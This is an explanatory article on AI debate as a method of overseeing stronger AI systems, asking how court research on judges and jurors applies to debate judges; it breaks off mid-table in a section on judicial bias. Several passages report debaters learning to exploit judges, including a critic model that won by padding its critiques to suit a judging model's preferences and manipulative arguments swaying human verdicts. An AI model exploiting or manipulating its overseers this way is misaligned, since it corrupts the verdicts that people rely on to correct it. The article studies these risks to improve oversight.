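# How far court research on judges and jurors applies to humans judging AI debates

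## AI debate and the comparison with courts

AI debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue and a human or a weaker model decides which of them is right. It is one of several methods for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. The hope is that a person who could not check an answer alone can still tell which side has the better argument. Developers can then use that decision to train the two systems or to check their output. The person who decides is called the debate judge here, to avoid confusion with the trial judge in a court.

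For centuries, courts have put people in a position similar to that of AI debate judges. When a trial depends on whether a drug caused an illness, people with no medical training have to choose between doctors who disagree. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied how expertise, training and bias affect such choices, and most of their evidence comes from the United States. Research on debate judges is much newer and there is much less of it. Whether court research can help fill the gap depends on how similar the two settings are.

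### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the simplest version as a game with five steps:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each system states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The debate judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
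5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss. Each system plays to make its own win as likely as possible.

The debate judge also needs an instruction for step 4, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the debate judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, without covering all the merits of both places. A system that abandons its line, for example if Alice switches to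 Hawaii, loses. If both systems play well, the line they follow is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The argument models the judge as a fast algorithm H, which alone can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one system may propose a supporting argument x for H to check, H can settle any question q in the class NP, where the answer is yes exactly when some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first system wins only if some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). If the number of turns grows in step with the size of the question, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can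 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice claims to know how many primes lie below some very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and Bob points again. For a number with n binary digits, about n rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, which H can test without having to count any primes.

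Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The theorem establishes that for each problem in PSPACE one can *choose* a judge H that makes the game work. It does not follow that a human is a suitable H.

### Why everything rests on the verdict

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an opponent can usually expose a lying system, and the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the claim empirical, and their own evidence for it was slight. In their one formal experiment, the judge was a small image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won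 88.9% of the time. They also built a website where people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie there, but they played those games informally and reported no figures.

The five steps reward a system when the debate judge decides in its favour, without checking its answer against an answer key. Training therefore pushes systems toward whatever answers judges tend to prefer, which may be true ones but may also be long or confident ones. The effect extends well beyond the debates that people watch. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. A consistent human error would presumably pass into that model. They also note that once training is over, the developer can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

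Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed the mechanism working in real training at Google DeepMind, with a weaker model judging in place of the human. One system wrote solutions to mathematics problems and a critic argued that they were wrong. The judging model voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to produce answers that the judging model favoured, and its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell. With the critic, accuracy held up for many more training steps and peaked about two percentage points higher.

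That result is good news for debate, but it depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judging model favored longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A human judge may not favor longer critiques, but training would still reward players for exploiting whatever weaknesses that judge has.

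Some recent evidence also bears on the central claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of judging models read a debate and then discuss it among themselves. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone member with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the claim, but the evidence is weak because the models were persuading each other after the debate rather than debating before a judge, and panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern.

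### Consultancy

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. In that study, debate judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended a different answer and could quote short passages from it. In a consultancy, one person who had read the story defended an answer that was right half the time, and the judge could question that person. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a system that the human cannot check may learn only to sound right.

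When the debaters were skilled humans, many of them from New York University's debate team, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges in 40% of cases. Debate lost its advantage when GPT-4 argued instead, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues attributed this partly to GPT-4 arguing badly for wrong answers.

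Later systems argue better, and later results with human debate judges favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known scientific and technical topics, and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A 16-point improvement is large for one short debate, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

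Some of debate's lead may come from how researchers set up the comparison. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser. The gap between 84% and 74% therefore measures how much an opponent helps a judge whose only adviser may well have been told to mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats "open consultancy", which does not make the consultant argue for a wrong answer, as the cleaner baseline. Courts rarely offer a clean contrast between hearing one side and hearing both, since both sides normally speak in a contested trial.

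### The parts of a trial

A trial has two parties, such as a prosecutor and a defendant or two companies in a dispute, usually represented by lawyers. A fact-finder decides what happened. In the United States, the fact-finder is often a jury and sometimes the trial judge, who rules on questions of law in either case. Expert witnesses explain technical facts. In American trials, each party usually picks and pays its own experts, and the other side's lawyer may cross-examine them. The losing party can appeal to a higher court, which mostly reviews whether the trial judge applied the law correctly and does not hear the witnesses again.

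The judge in an AI debate is most like the fact-finder in a trial, the judge or jury who decides the disputed facts. An AI debater has both an expert witness's knowledge and a lawyer's task of winning. The five-step game has no equivalent of an appeal.

### Who has compared debates with trials

The comparison with courts dates from the original proposal for AI debate. In it, Irving and colleagues call adversarial debates between humans a useful analogy. They single out legal argument because there experts explain details to judges or juries with no knowledge of the field. They write that a better understanding of when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines. They also name two differences between human and machine debates.

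Under the original proposal for AI debate, unlike in a trial, neither side has to defend a position it knows is false. A lawyer argues for the client, whatever the facts. The two AI systems choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer, so the design is not meant to reward either of them for fooling the debate judge. However, most of the evidence on human debate judges comes from experiments that are more like trials in this respect, because they assigned each debater a side. Michael and colleagues did this to test whether debate judges could find the right answer when someone was defending the wrong one. Carro and colleagues also assigned sides.

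The other difference is that a system can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, even if the opponent made several, which is not how most human debates work. Short debates need this rule because it lets one line of argument stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues concede that people may find it unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the debate judge may still believe the moving one. A juror would be entitled to do so, since a case can survive the loss of one argument. The rule also fits badly with conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence added together, as much proof in court does. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only where the debater has overstated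 it.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for research on the human side of methods such as debate and counted law among the neighbouring fields that could contribute. In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe proposed borrowing from the rules on what a fact-finder may hear. Debaters could be trained to avoid certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could screen out those arguments before the debate judge sees them.

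Debate researchers use the term "cross-examination" for a device that no lawyer has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a debater may at any point erase its opponent's memory of the debate so far, ask the opponent whether some proposition is true, and carry the answer back into the main argument. The opponent therefore can't keep its story consistent by remembering what it said earlier, as a human witness can.

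Michael and colleagues considered which criticisms of adversarial trials would apply to machines. Critics say that outcomes depend on which side has the more skilful lawyer, that American prosecutors have more money and better access to evidence than defendants, that lawyers spring surprises on each other, and that trials are so slow and costly that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead. Using the same model on both sides deals with the unequal skill and resources, and a long debate between machines costs little. Some legal systems avoid the contest by having a neutral magistrate investigate. That wouldn't help here, because an AI magistrate would already need to be seeking the truth, and debate is supposed to solve the problem of getting AI systems to do so. The remaining criticism is that two hostile versions of the facts may not together give a true one, which Michael and colleagues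 leave as an open question.

These comparisons are based on how trials are structured, not on measurements of how often judges and jurors reach the right answer, which is the kind of evidence that would be relevant to debate judges.

### A test for transfer

A court finding transfers if it holds for debate judges in the same direction and at roughly the same size. The test for this is the present reference's own and has four conditions, all of which a finding has to meet:

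1. The finding measures accuracy.
2. Similar material reaches the person deciding.
3. The capability gap lies within the range studied.
4. The advocates are no better fitted to that person's weaknesses than lawyers are.

The first condition matters because a debate is meant to reach the right answer. Debate researchers pick questions whose answers they know. In a real trial, usually nobody knows the right answer for certain, so many court studies measure something else, such as how often a higher court overturns a ruling.

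The second condition matters because debate's advantage seems to depend heavily on what the debate judge can see. The human debates that Michael and colleagues ran revealed on average 3.5% of the story, and much of the benefit came from which quotations the debaters chose. When the debate judge, whether a person or a model, has the same material as the debaters, the benefit is smaller and less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes smaller gains over consultancy in earlier tests on mathematics, coding and logic, and Carro and colleagues report that in such settings debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

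The capability gap is how much more able the debaters or experts are than the person judging them. Courts are familiar with one kind of gap, between specialists and laypeople. Debate experiments have mostly studied an even narrower one, between people who have read a text and people who have not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that the future gap between AI systems and their judges will probably have many other aspects. It also discusses an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges who have at least some minimum level of ability. If so, findings about judges below that level could be useless for predicting how judges above it would perform, and vice versa.

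The fourth condition asks whether AI debaters go further than lawyers in exploiting what persuades a judge. Lawyers already look for such advantages. Carro and colleagues open their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim that jury selection wins or loses the case. But there is reason to expect that AI debaters could go further. A lawyer learns from a career's worth of verdicts, most of them unexplained, while training can adjust an AI debater after each of a vast number of verdicts. The forum essay *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate to a market. If shoppers believe that a lollipop will give them three times the pleasure it really does, an efficient market will supply too many lollipops, and making the market more efficient will not help. By this analogy, debaters who are good enough will exploit any difference between what is true and what persuades the debate judge.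 The essay gives no data, but the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained exploited such a difference in a judging model. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also found that manipulative arguments moved human verdicts toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

A reader can check the first two conditions from the court study and the debate protocol. The other two also depend on the AI systems, so the same finding may apply to debates between this year's models but not to debates between later ones.

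In a hypothetical study of a trial about a fingerprint, the researchers know who left the print. Some mock jurors hear one fingerprint examiner, and others also hear a second examiner dispute the first. The jurors who hear both name the right person more often. The study measures accuracy, so it meets the first condition. Two AI systems then argue about a print before a debate judge who sees the same images the jurors saw. If the systems know about as much as a good examiner, and nobody has trained them on human verdicts, the finding plausibly transfers. If the developer has instead rewarded them over many thousands of debates for persuading people like this judge, the fourth condition probably fails, and the jurors' improvement is no longer a good basis for predicting the judge's.

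## Subject expertise and the accuracy of trial judges

A developer who wants better debate judges could use people who have already decided many similar debates, send judges on a short course in the subject, or hire specialists. Researchers in the United States have studied rough counterparts of all three among court judges. Patent cases give evidence about experience. Antitrust cases, which concern monopolies, mergers and price-fixing, give evidence about a short economics course and how specialists vote. Researchers who tried to measure accuracy had to infer it from the results of appeals, a measure that has serious problems.

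### Patent judges and practice

A patent lawsuit in the United States usually starts in a federal district court, whose judges hear nearly every kind of federal case. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, traced 15,264 patent cases filed between 1995 and 2003 to 1,189 judges. Four of those judges had more than 100 patent cases each, while the median judge had seven over the whole period. Patent appeals from every district go to one specialised court, the Federal Circuit, whose judges each see about forty patent cases a year.

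Many lawyers thought that the trial judges had too little practice. Losing parties appealed about half of all patent judgments, compared with about a tenth of judgments in other areas. The Federal Circuit disagreed with trial judges especially often about claim construction, which means deciding what the words of a patent cover. The trial judge does this even when there is a jury. In separate studies, David Schwartz and Kimberly Moore found that just under 40% of appealed claim constructions had at least one error.

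If lack of practice caused the reversals, the Federal Circuit should reverse experienced judges less often. Schwartz found no relationship between experience and reversal rates in a large set of claim construction rulings. Nancy Olson sorted a smaller set into three levels of experience and found no obvious trend. According to Kesan and Ball, both studies compared raw reversal rates without adjusting for differences between cases or districts.

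Kesan and Ball's unadjusted reversal rates look much the same for judges with the most patent cases as for judges overall. They collected 809 appealed rulings on patent issues, which came from only 234 of the 1,189 judges. The Federal Circuit reversed at least part of 40.5% of these rulings. The rate was 40.7% for the five judges with the most patent cases and 38.6% for the top hundred. The top five had a lower rate of complete reversals (24%, against 32% for all judges), but they account for just 54 rulings.

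Adjusting for other factors can change such a comparison substantially. Suppose the appeal court reverses an experienced judge in 40% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, and a novice in 50% of hard cases and 30% of easy ones. If 80% of the experienced judge's cases are hard but only 20% of the novice's are, their overall reversal rates are 36% and 34%. The experienced judge looks slightly worse despite doing ten percentage points better on both kinds of case. This could happen in patent law, because nine of the ten most experienced judges sat in the ten districts with the most patent cases, and the technology in dispute may be harder there.

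Kesan and Ball therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. They adjusted for the district, its caseload, the type of technology, the legal issue, the year, and the judge's total time on the bench. They also adjusted for whether an appeal judge had dissented, which they took as a sign of a difficult question. Courts assign patent cases almost at random among a district's judges, so comparing judges within a district is fairer than comparing them across the country.

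With these adjustments, patent experience did go with fewer reversals:

| Ruling under appeal | Experience compared | Predicted chance of reversal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infringement (all issues modelled together) | 11 or 60 patent cases since 1995 | 26% or 19% |
| Infringement (all issues modelled together) | 3 or 28 patent cases in the last three years | 26% or 16% |
| Infringement (modelled separately) | Low or high recent patent experience | 45% or 15% |
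| Claim construction | Low or high recent patent experience | 48% or 33% |
| Claim construction | 5 or 20 earlier claim constructions | 48% or 44% |

A judge's total years on the bench had no detectable effect on reversals. Experience with patent cases seemed to help, especially recent experience. For claim construction, the total number of patent cases a judge had previously handled had no detectable effect, which agrees with Schwartz and Olson, but the number in the last three years did.

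The effect was clear when Kesan and Ball counted partial reversals, but weak or absent across all issues when they counted only complete reversals. The 45% figure for infringement is well above the 27% of infringement rulings that the Federal Circuit actually reversed in whole or part, so the fall from 45% to 15% probably exaggerates the benefit. The claim construction counts in the last row are incomplete, because court dockets often do not show that a judge made such a ruling. Kesan and Ball warn readers not to use their model to predict reversals, because it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

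It is also unclear whether hard districts had been masking the effect. Very few individual districts differed detectably from the baseline in their reversal rates, and caseload did not matter. The legal issue and the presence of a dissent mattered much more. Adjusting for a dissent is awkward because it comes after the trial judge's ruling. If appeal judges dissent more often when their colleagues reverse, adjusting for dissents partly adjusts for the outcome itself.

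Before this question was settled, Congress created a ten-year pilot programme, signed into law in January 2011, to build up patent expertise in at least six district courts. Judges in those courts could choose whether to take part, and the programme would steer patent cases toward those who did. Kesan and Ball wrote while courts were still applying to join, so they could only forecast the programme's effects. They thought there was a "real but modest case" for creating a specialised trial court. An evaluation of the pilot would have to account for the judges having volunteered. If their rulings held up better than their colleagues' did, the reason might be practice, or it might be the interest in patents that led them to sign up.

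Comparisons with other countries provide little evidence on whether subject expertise makes trial judges more accurate. Donna Gitter found that appeal courts reverse claim constructions less often in the United Kingdom, which has specialist patent judges, than in the United States. But the two countries also differ in many ways other than who tries the case.

### Antitrust judges and a short course

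Practice takes years, so training is more attractive for anyone who needs many debate judges quickly. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, studied 714 published antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. District judges made 641, and administrative law judges, who hear cases inside a government agency, made the other 73.

The training was a basic economics course run by the Law and Economics Center at George Mason University, where Wright worked. It lasted about two and a half weeks and covered subjects like how competitive markets work and how to convert future sums into present values. Critics have called the centre's programmes junkets that promote free-market views. Judges who had taken the course made 97 of the 714 decisions.

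Baye and Wright sorted the cases by searching each written decision for 14 terms, including "econometrics", "regression", "economist" and "expert report". They classed a case as complex if any of the terms appeared, which gave 222 complex cases and 492 simple ones.

Their main outcome was whether a party appealed, and they used reversals only as a secondary check. Parties in antitrust cases often hire economists, who can tell them whether the judge got the economics wrong. An appeal costs money, so a party that files one presumably thinks it has found a mistake that a higher court would correct. Kesan and Ball, by contrast, left appeal rates out of their study of accuracy because parties often appeal for strategic reasons.

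The losing side appealed about 51% of the complex decisions and 26% of the simple ones. It appealed 23% of the decisions by trained judges and 36% of those by untrained judges. Much of that second gap comes from the administrative law judges. None of them had taken the training course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions to the agency that employed the judges. Without the administrative law judges' 73 decisions, the appeal rates are 23% for trained judges and 28% for untrained judges.

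The more informative estimates adjust for the court, the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the year. In simple cases, decisions by judges who had taken the course were about 11 percentage points less likely to be appealed, though this result was only marginally significant in the most heavily adjusted version. In complex cases, their decisions were about 9 points more likely to be appealed, but that difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Baye and Wright conclude that basic economics helps judges with simple antitrust cases but is not enough for complex ones.

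The study found no sign that the course helped in complex cases, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction in appeals as large as the one in simple cases.

The benefit in simple cases is also a little odd. A case counts as simple if the judge's decision never mentions an economist, a regression or an expert report, so it is hard to see why an economics course would make its main difference there. Perhaps every antitrust dispute involves some basic economics, or perhaps judges who spend more than two weeks on a course are more careful in general. Baye and Wright suggest instead that the judges who attend are the ones who know least economics, in which case the comparison would understate what they learned. Another problem is that the judges themselves wrote the decisions that Baye and Wright searched. A judge fresh from an economics course may use the word "econometrics" where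 another judge would not, which would make a simple case count as complex.

Judges who had already written more antitrust decisions faced fewer appeals, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant, so there was no clear evidence that practice can substitute for training. This only weakly contradicts the patent results, because most of the antitrust judges had written few or no earlier antitrust decisions, which left little variation to study.

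A technical background would not obviously help judges more than a short course. Baye and Wright cite patent research by Moore, who compared Federal Circuit judges with and without technical backgrounds and found no difference in reversal rates.

The complex cases are the relevant ones for AI debate, because a debate judge who could answer a question after a short course wouldn't need two AI systems to argue about it. If the antitrust pattern carried over, training debate judges in the basics would help most with the questions that least need a debate. This possibility is a reason to test such training before relying on it, but the court evidence is too thin to be a reason against it.

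### Specialists and ideology

Expertise could also change how judges use opinions they already hold. In *Judicial Specialization and Ideological Decision Making in the US Courts of Appeals*, Curry and Miller looked at 606 votes by 112 judges in 202 antitrust appeals between 1995 and 2005. The judges sat in panels of three, in courts that hear all kinds of cases. Liberals in the United States tend to favour stricter antitrust enforcement than conservatives do, so Curry and Miller counted a vote to find an antitrust violation as liberal. They estimated each judge's ideology from the politicians involved in the appointment, meaning the president and any senators of the president's party from the judge's state.

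They separated two kinds of specialist. Subject experts had a background in antitrust before they became judges, for example from working at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. Opinion specialists wrote more of their court's antitrust opinions than chance would predict. The table gives the predicted chance of a liberal vote for judges near each end of the ideological range:

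| Type of judge | Very liberal judge | Very conservative judge | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion specialist | 49% | 17% | 32 points |
| Subject expert | 37% | 26% | 11 points |
| Neither | 23% | 24% | About zero |

So ideology predicted the votes of opinion specialists well but those of non-specialists poorly. Years on the court did not change how well ideology predicted votes. Curry and Miller explain the pattern with psychological research showing that people who know a subject well hold more consistent attitudes about it. A judge who knows antitrust law can see what a general view about government and markets implies for a particular merger, and may be more confident in acting on it.

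There were only five opinion specialists, and the estimates for them are imprecise, though the result held when Curry and Miller removed each of the five in turn. The evidence on subject experts is weaker, because their 11-point gap was only borderline significant once the model also included opinion specialists. Causation may also run the other way. Judges presumably become opinion specialists by letting colleagues know that they want antitrust cases, and those who want them may already have had strong views.

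None of this shows that specialists vote wrongly, since antitrust appeals depend largely on legal questions, some of which may have no answer that both liberals and conservatives would accept. But if a case does have a right answer, two specialists who disagree about it cannot both be right, and knowing more had evidently not led these specialists to agree. Developers therefore have reason not to assume that expert judges will be more neutral than other people in debates on politically charged questions. This is much less relevant to a debate about, say, whether a proof contains an error.

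In *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law* (2012), Chad Oldfather drew on psychological research about expertise and concluded that specialist judges would nearly always work faster but were unlikely to make better decisions. The patent data support his claim about speed, since a judge with a lot of recent patent experience finished a case about a month sooner than one with little, when the median case lasted nine or ten months. The data contradict his claim about quality only if fewer reversals mean fewer mistakes.

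### What a reversal measures

A reversal means that a higher court disagreed with a trial judge. Kesan and Ball chose this measure because, they say, it is nearly impossible to check directly whether a judge decided correctly. But the higher court may itself be wrong, and it reviews only rulings that somebody appeals.

Suppose two judges each make 100 rulings. Judge A gets 10 wrong and Judge B gets 20 wrong. The losing parties appeal half of the wrong rulings and a tenth of the right ones. The appeal court reverses 80% of the wrong rulings it sees and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. Judge A's reversal rate is then 35% and Judge B's is 49%, so the better judge has the lower rate. Now suppose that parties who lose before Judge A appeal only 2% of the right rulings, perhaps because Judge A explains decisions well. The last column shows what happens:

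| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge A, with fewer appeals of right rulings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rulings | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Appeals of wrong rulings | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Appeals of right rulings | 9 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Reversals of wrong rulings | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Reversals of right rulings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Reversal rate | 4.9 of 14 = 35% | 8.8 of 18 = 49% | 4.18 of 6.8 = 61% |

Judge A now has a higher reversal rate than Judge B, despite making half as many mistakes and no more than before. The rate rose because the parties have stopped bringing the hopeless appeals that had kept it down.

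In general, let *e* be the share of a judge's rulings that are wrong. Let *w* and *r* be the shares of wrong and right rulings that the losing side appeals, and let *p* and *q* be the chances that the appeal court reverses a wrong ruling and a right one. Then:

reversal rate = (*e·w·p* + (1 − *e*)·*r·q*) / (*e·w* + (1 − *e*)·*r*)

Only *e* measures the judge's accuracy. To work out *e* from the reversal rate, a researcher needs to know the other four quantities, or at least that they are the same for every judge.

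They may not be the same, because the chance *p* depends on how closely the appeal court reviews the ruling. In the period Kesan and Ball studied, the Federal Circuit decided claim construction without deferring to the trial judge. It reversed, at least in part, half of the claim constructions it reviewed and 27% of the infringement rulings that did not depend on claim construction. This difference does not necessarily mean that trial judges were worse at claim construction. Moore found that appeal courts upheld judges and juries equally often in patent cases, but she warned against reading this as equal accuracy, because juries give no reasons and appeal courts defer to them more.

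Whether a trial ruling survives appeal can also depend on which judges hear the appeal. R. Polk Wagner and Lee Petherbridge found that the Federal Circuit was sharply divided between two approaches to claim construction, and that outcomes varied with the three judges on the panel. Appeal courts also have to keep the law uniform. When two trial judges adopt different but defensible readings, the appeal court may choose one of them, even though neither judge made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

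The same arithmetic can produce something like the patent result without any gain in accuracy. Judge B gets 20 rulings in 100 wrong. If losing parties appealed 20% of Judge B's right rulings instead of 10%, the reversal rate would fall from 49% to 37%. Kesan and Ball predict a slightly smaller drop, from 26% to 16%, for a judge with much more recent patent experience. Parties might well appeal more right rulings when more money is at stake, and Kesan and Ball did not have data on the stakes. The reversal rate would also fall, to 38%, if the appeal court trusted a judge with a reputation in patent law and reversed only 60% of that judge's wrong rulings. There is no direct evidence that either thing happened, but the data cannot rule them out. Experience may make judges more accurate, but that is only one of several possible explanations.

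Baye and Wright avoid part of this problem by counting appeals. If losing parties rarely appeal right rulings, Judge A faces 6.8 appeals per 100 rulings and Judge B faces 18, so the counts rank the two judges correctly. But if Judge A's cases involved so much money that losing parties appealed 20% of the right rulings, Judge A would face 23 appeals per 100 rulings and again look worse than Judge B. Baye and Wright say the most important gap in their analysis is that it doesn't measure the stakes of each case.

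They also report reversals, but the data are limited. Higher courts reversed 3 of the 22 appealed decisions by trained judges (14%). For untrained judges, the figures work out to 52 reversals in 219 appeals (24%). Trained judges therefore did better on reversals, as they did on appeals, but the difference in reversal rates was not statistically significant, and one or two more reversals of trained judges would have removed most of it.

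It would be better to divide reversals by all of a judge's rulings, including those that nobody appealed. In the example, Judge A would then have between 4 and 6 reversals per 100 rulings in every version, and Judge B would have 9. The comparison still depends on losing parties spotting and appealing the same share of each judge's mistakes. A mistake that neither side notices never reaches the appeal court, and in a highly technical case these mistakes may matter most.

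### Scoring judges on the same question

Part of the problem is that the judges in these studies decided different cases. Eric Hansford's *Measuring the effects of specialization with circuit split resolutions* proposes a measure for appeal courts that avoids this. The United States has twelve regional appeal courts, and when two of them answer the same legal question differently, lawyers call the disagreement a circuit split. The Supreme Court typically takes cases to resolve these splits, and Hansford scored each court by how often the Supreme Court agreed with it.

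Hansford used the scores to test whether specialisation helps. The regional courts are all generalist, but some hear many more cases on a given subject than others. For instance, the one that covers New York hears over a third of federal securities appeals, and the one that covers Texas hears about half of immigration appeals. If specialisation improves decisions, the Supreme Court should side with these courts more often in the subjects they hear most. His results leaned that way, but he had few splits to work with and no single test was statistically significant.

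With this method, both courts have answered the same question, so neither can look worse just because it had harder ones. The other difficulty remains, because the Supreme Court's answer is also only the view of a higher court. And the method is hard to extend to trial judges, who mostly decide disputes about particular facts that no other court has heard.

Researchers who study AI debate know the correct answers to the questions being debated, so they can show the same debate to many judges and count how many get it right. Because they can measure accuracy directly, the patent and antitrust studies are more useful to them as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of how accurate debate judges would be. The most specific hypothesis comes from the patent data, where recent practice on the same kind of question seemed to help and general judging experience did not. Researchers could test this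 by giving some debate judges twenty debates on one subject, for example chemistry, and others twenty debates on mixed topics, then comparing the two groups on new chemistry debates. They would also need a third group with no practice to learn whether practice improves accuracy at all. This is unclear from the patent studies, because experienced judges may have learned only to write rulings that an appeal court would leave alone.

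## Bias in trained judges and in judges of AI debates

Knowing a subject and resisting errors of reasoning are different abilities. A judge who has tried fifty discrimination cases may know the law well and still award more money because a witness happened to mention a large sum. Reversal rates do not show why a judge went wrong, so they cannot measure the two abilities separately.

American law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have tested resistance to error directly by giving sitting judges short written cases, or vignettes. In most vignettes, the researchers randomly assign each judge one of two versions, which differ only in one detail that should not affect the decision. If the two groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the detail influenced them.

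### Generalist judges

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors:

- Anchoring: a number that happens to be at hand pulls an estimate toward it.
- Framing: people respond differently to the same outcome depending on whether they see it as a gain or a loss.
- Hindsight bias: an outcome seems more predictable once people know that it happened.
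- Inverse fallacy: people confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true with the chance that the claim is true given the evidence.
- Egocentric bias: people overrate their own abilities.

All five had a significant effect on the judges. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to framing and the inverse fallacy. But people who become judges differ from laypeople in many ways besides legal training, so training may not be the reason. In the same researchers' later work on hindsight, judges showed the bias in some vignettes but not in others.

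To explain such results, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, proposed that judges usually start with an intuitive answer and only sometimes override it by thinking the problem through. Part of their evidence came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

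The researchers gave the test to nearly half of Florida's trial judges. The 252 judges included in the results averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three. Students at the University of Michigan had averaged 1.18, students at Harvard 1.43 and students at MIT 2.18. Judges who gave the tempting wrong answers also tended to find the puzzles easier than judges who answered correctly.

### Specialist judges

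Bankruptcy judges hear only one kind of case, so studying them can help show whether specialisation protects against bias. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2007), in *Heuristics and Biases in Bankruptcy Judges*, gave them hypothetical cases designed to trigger errors like those above. The judges resisted some of the errors but not others.

The fullest results come from administrative law judges. *The "Hidden Judiciary"* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2009) suggests that these judges might do better than generalists because they usually specialise, other officials review more of their decisions, and they therefore get more feedback. The researchers tested 39 judges at a New York City conference and 103 at a national one. Both groups averaged just over ten years of experience. They averaged 1.33 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, about the same as the Florida judges.

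In the anchoring vignette, a company had fired Veronica Sanchez, a Mexican-American assistant, after she complained about a new manager. The manager had used racist language and told her to "go back to Mexico". The company did not deny this, but it disputed the damages because she had found comparable work immediately and it had since dismissed the manager. The judges had to decide how much to award her for mental anguish, based on evidence of anxiety, sleeplessness and bad dreams. They all read that Sanchez had mentioned a similar case on a court TV show, in which the claimant won damages. About half also read that the award was $415,300.

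That figure was legally irrelevant, but the median award was $50,000 among judges who saw it and $6,250 among those who did not. Of the judges who saw it, 8% awarded nothing, compared with 29% of the others. Neither a judge's years of experience nor their score on the puzzles made a detectable difference to the effect.

Three other vignettes gave these results:

| Vignette | What differed between versions | Result |
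| --- | --- | --- |
| A landlord charges different rents for different ways of paying (38 judges) | A $50 surcharge for paying by card, or a $50 discount for paying by cheque or cash | 47% called the surcharge unfair, 5% the discount |
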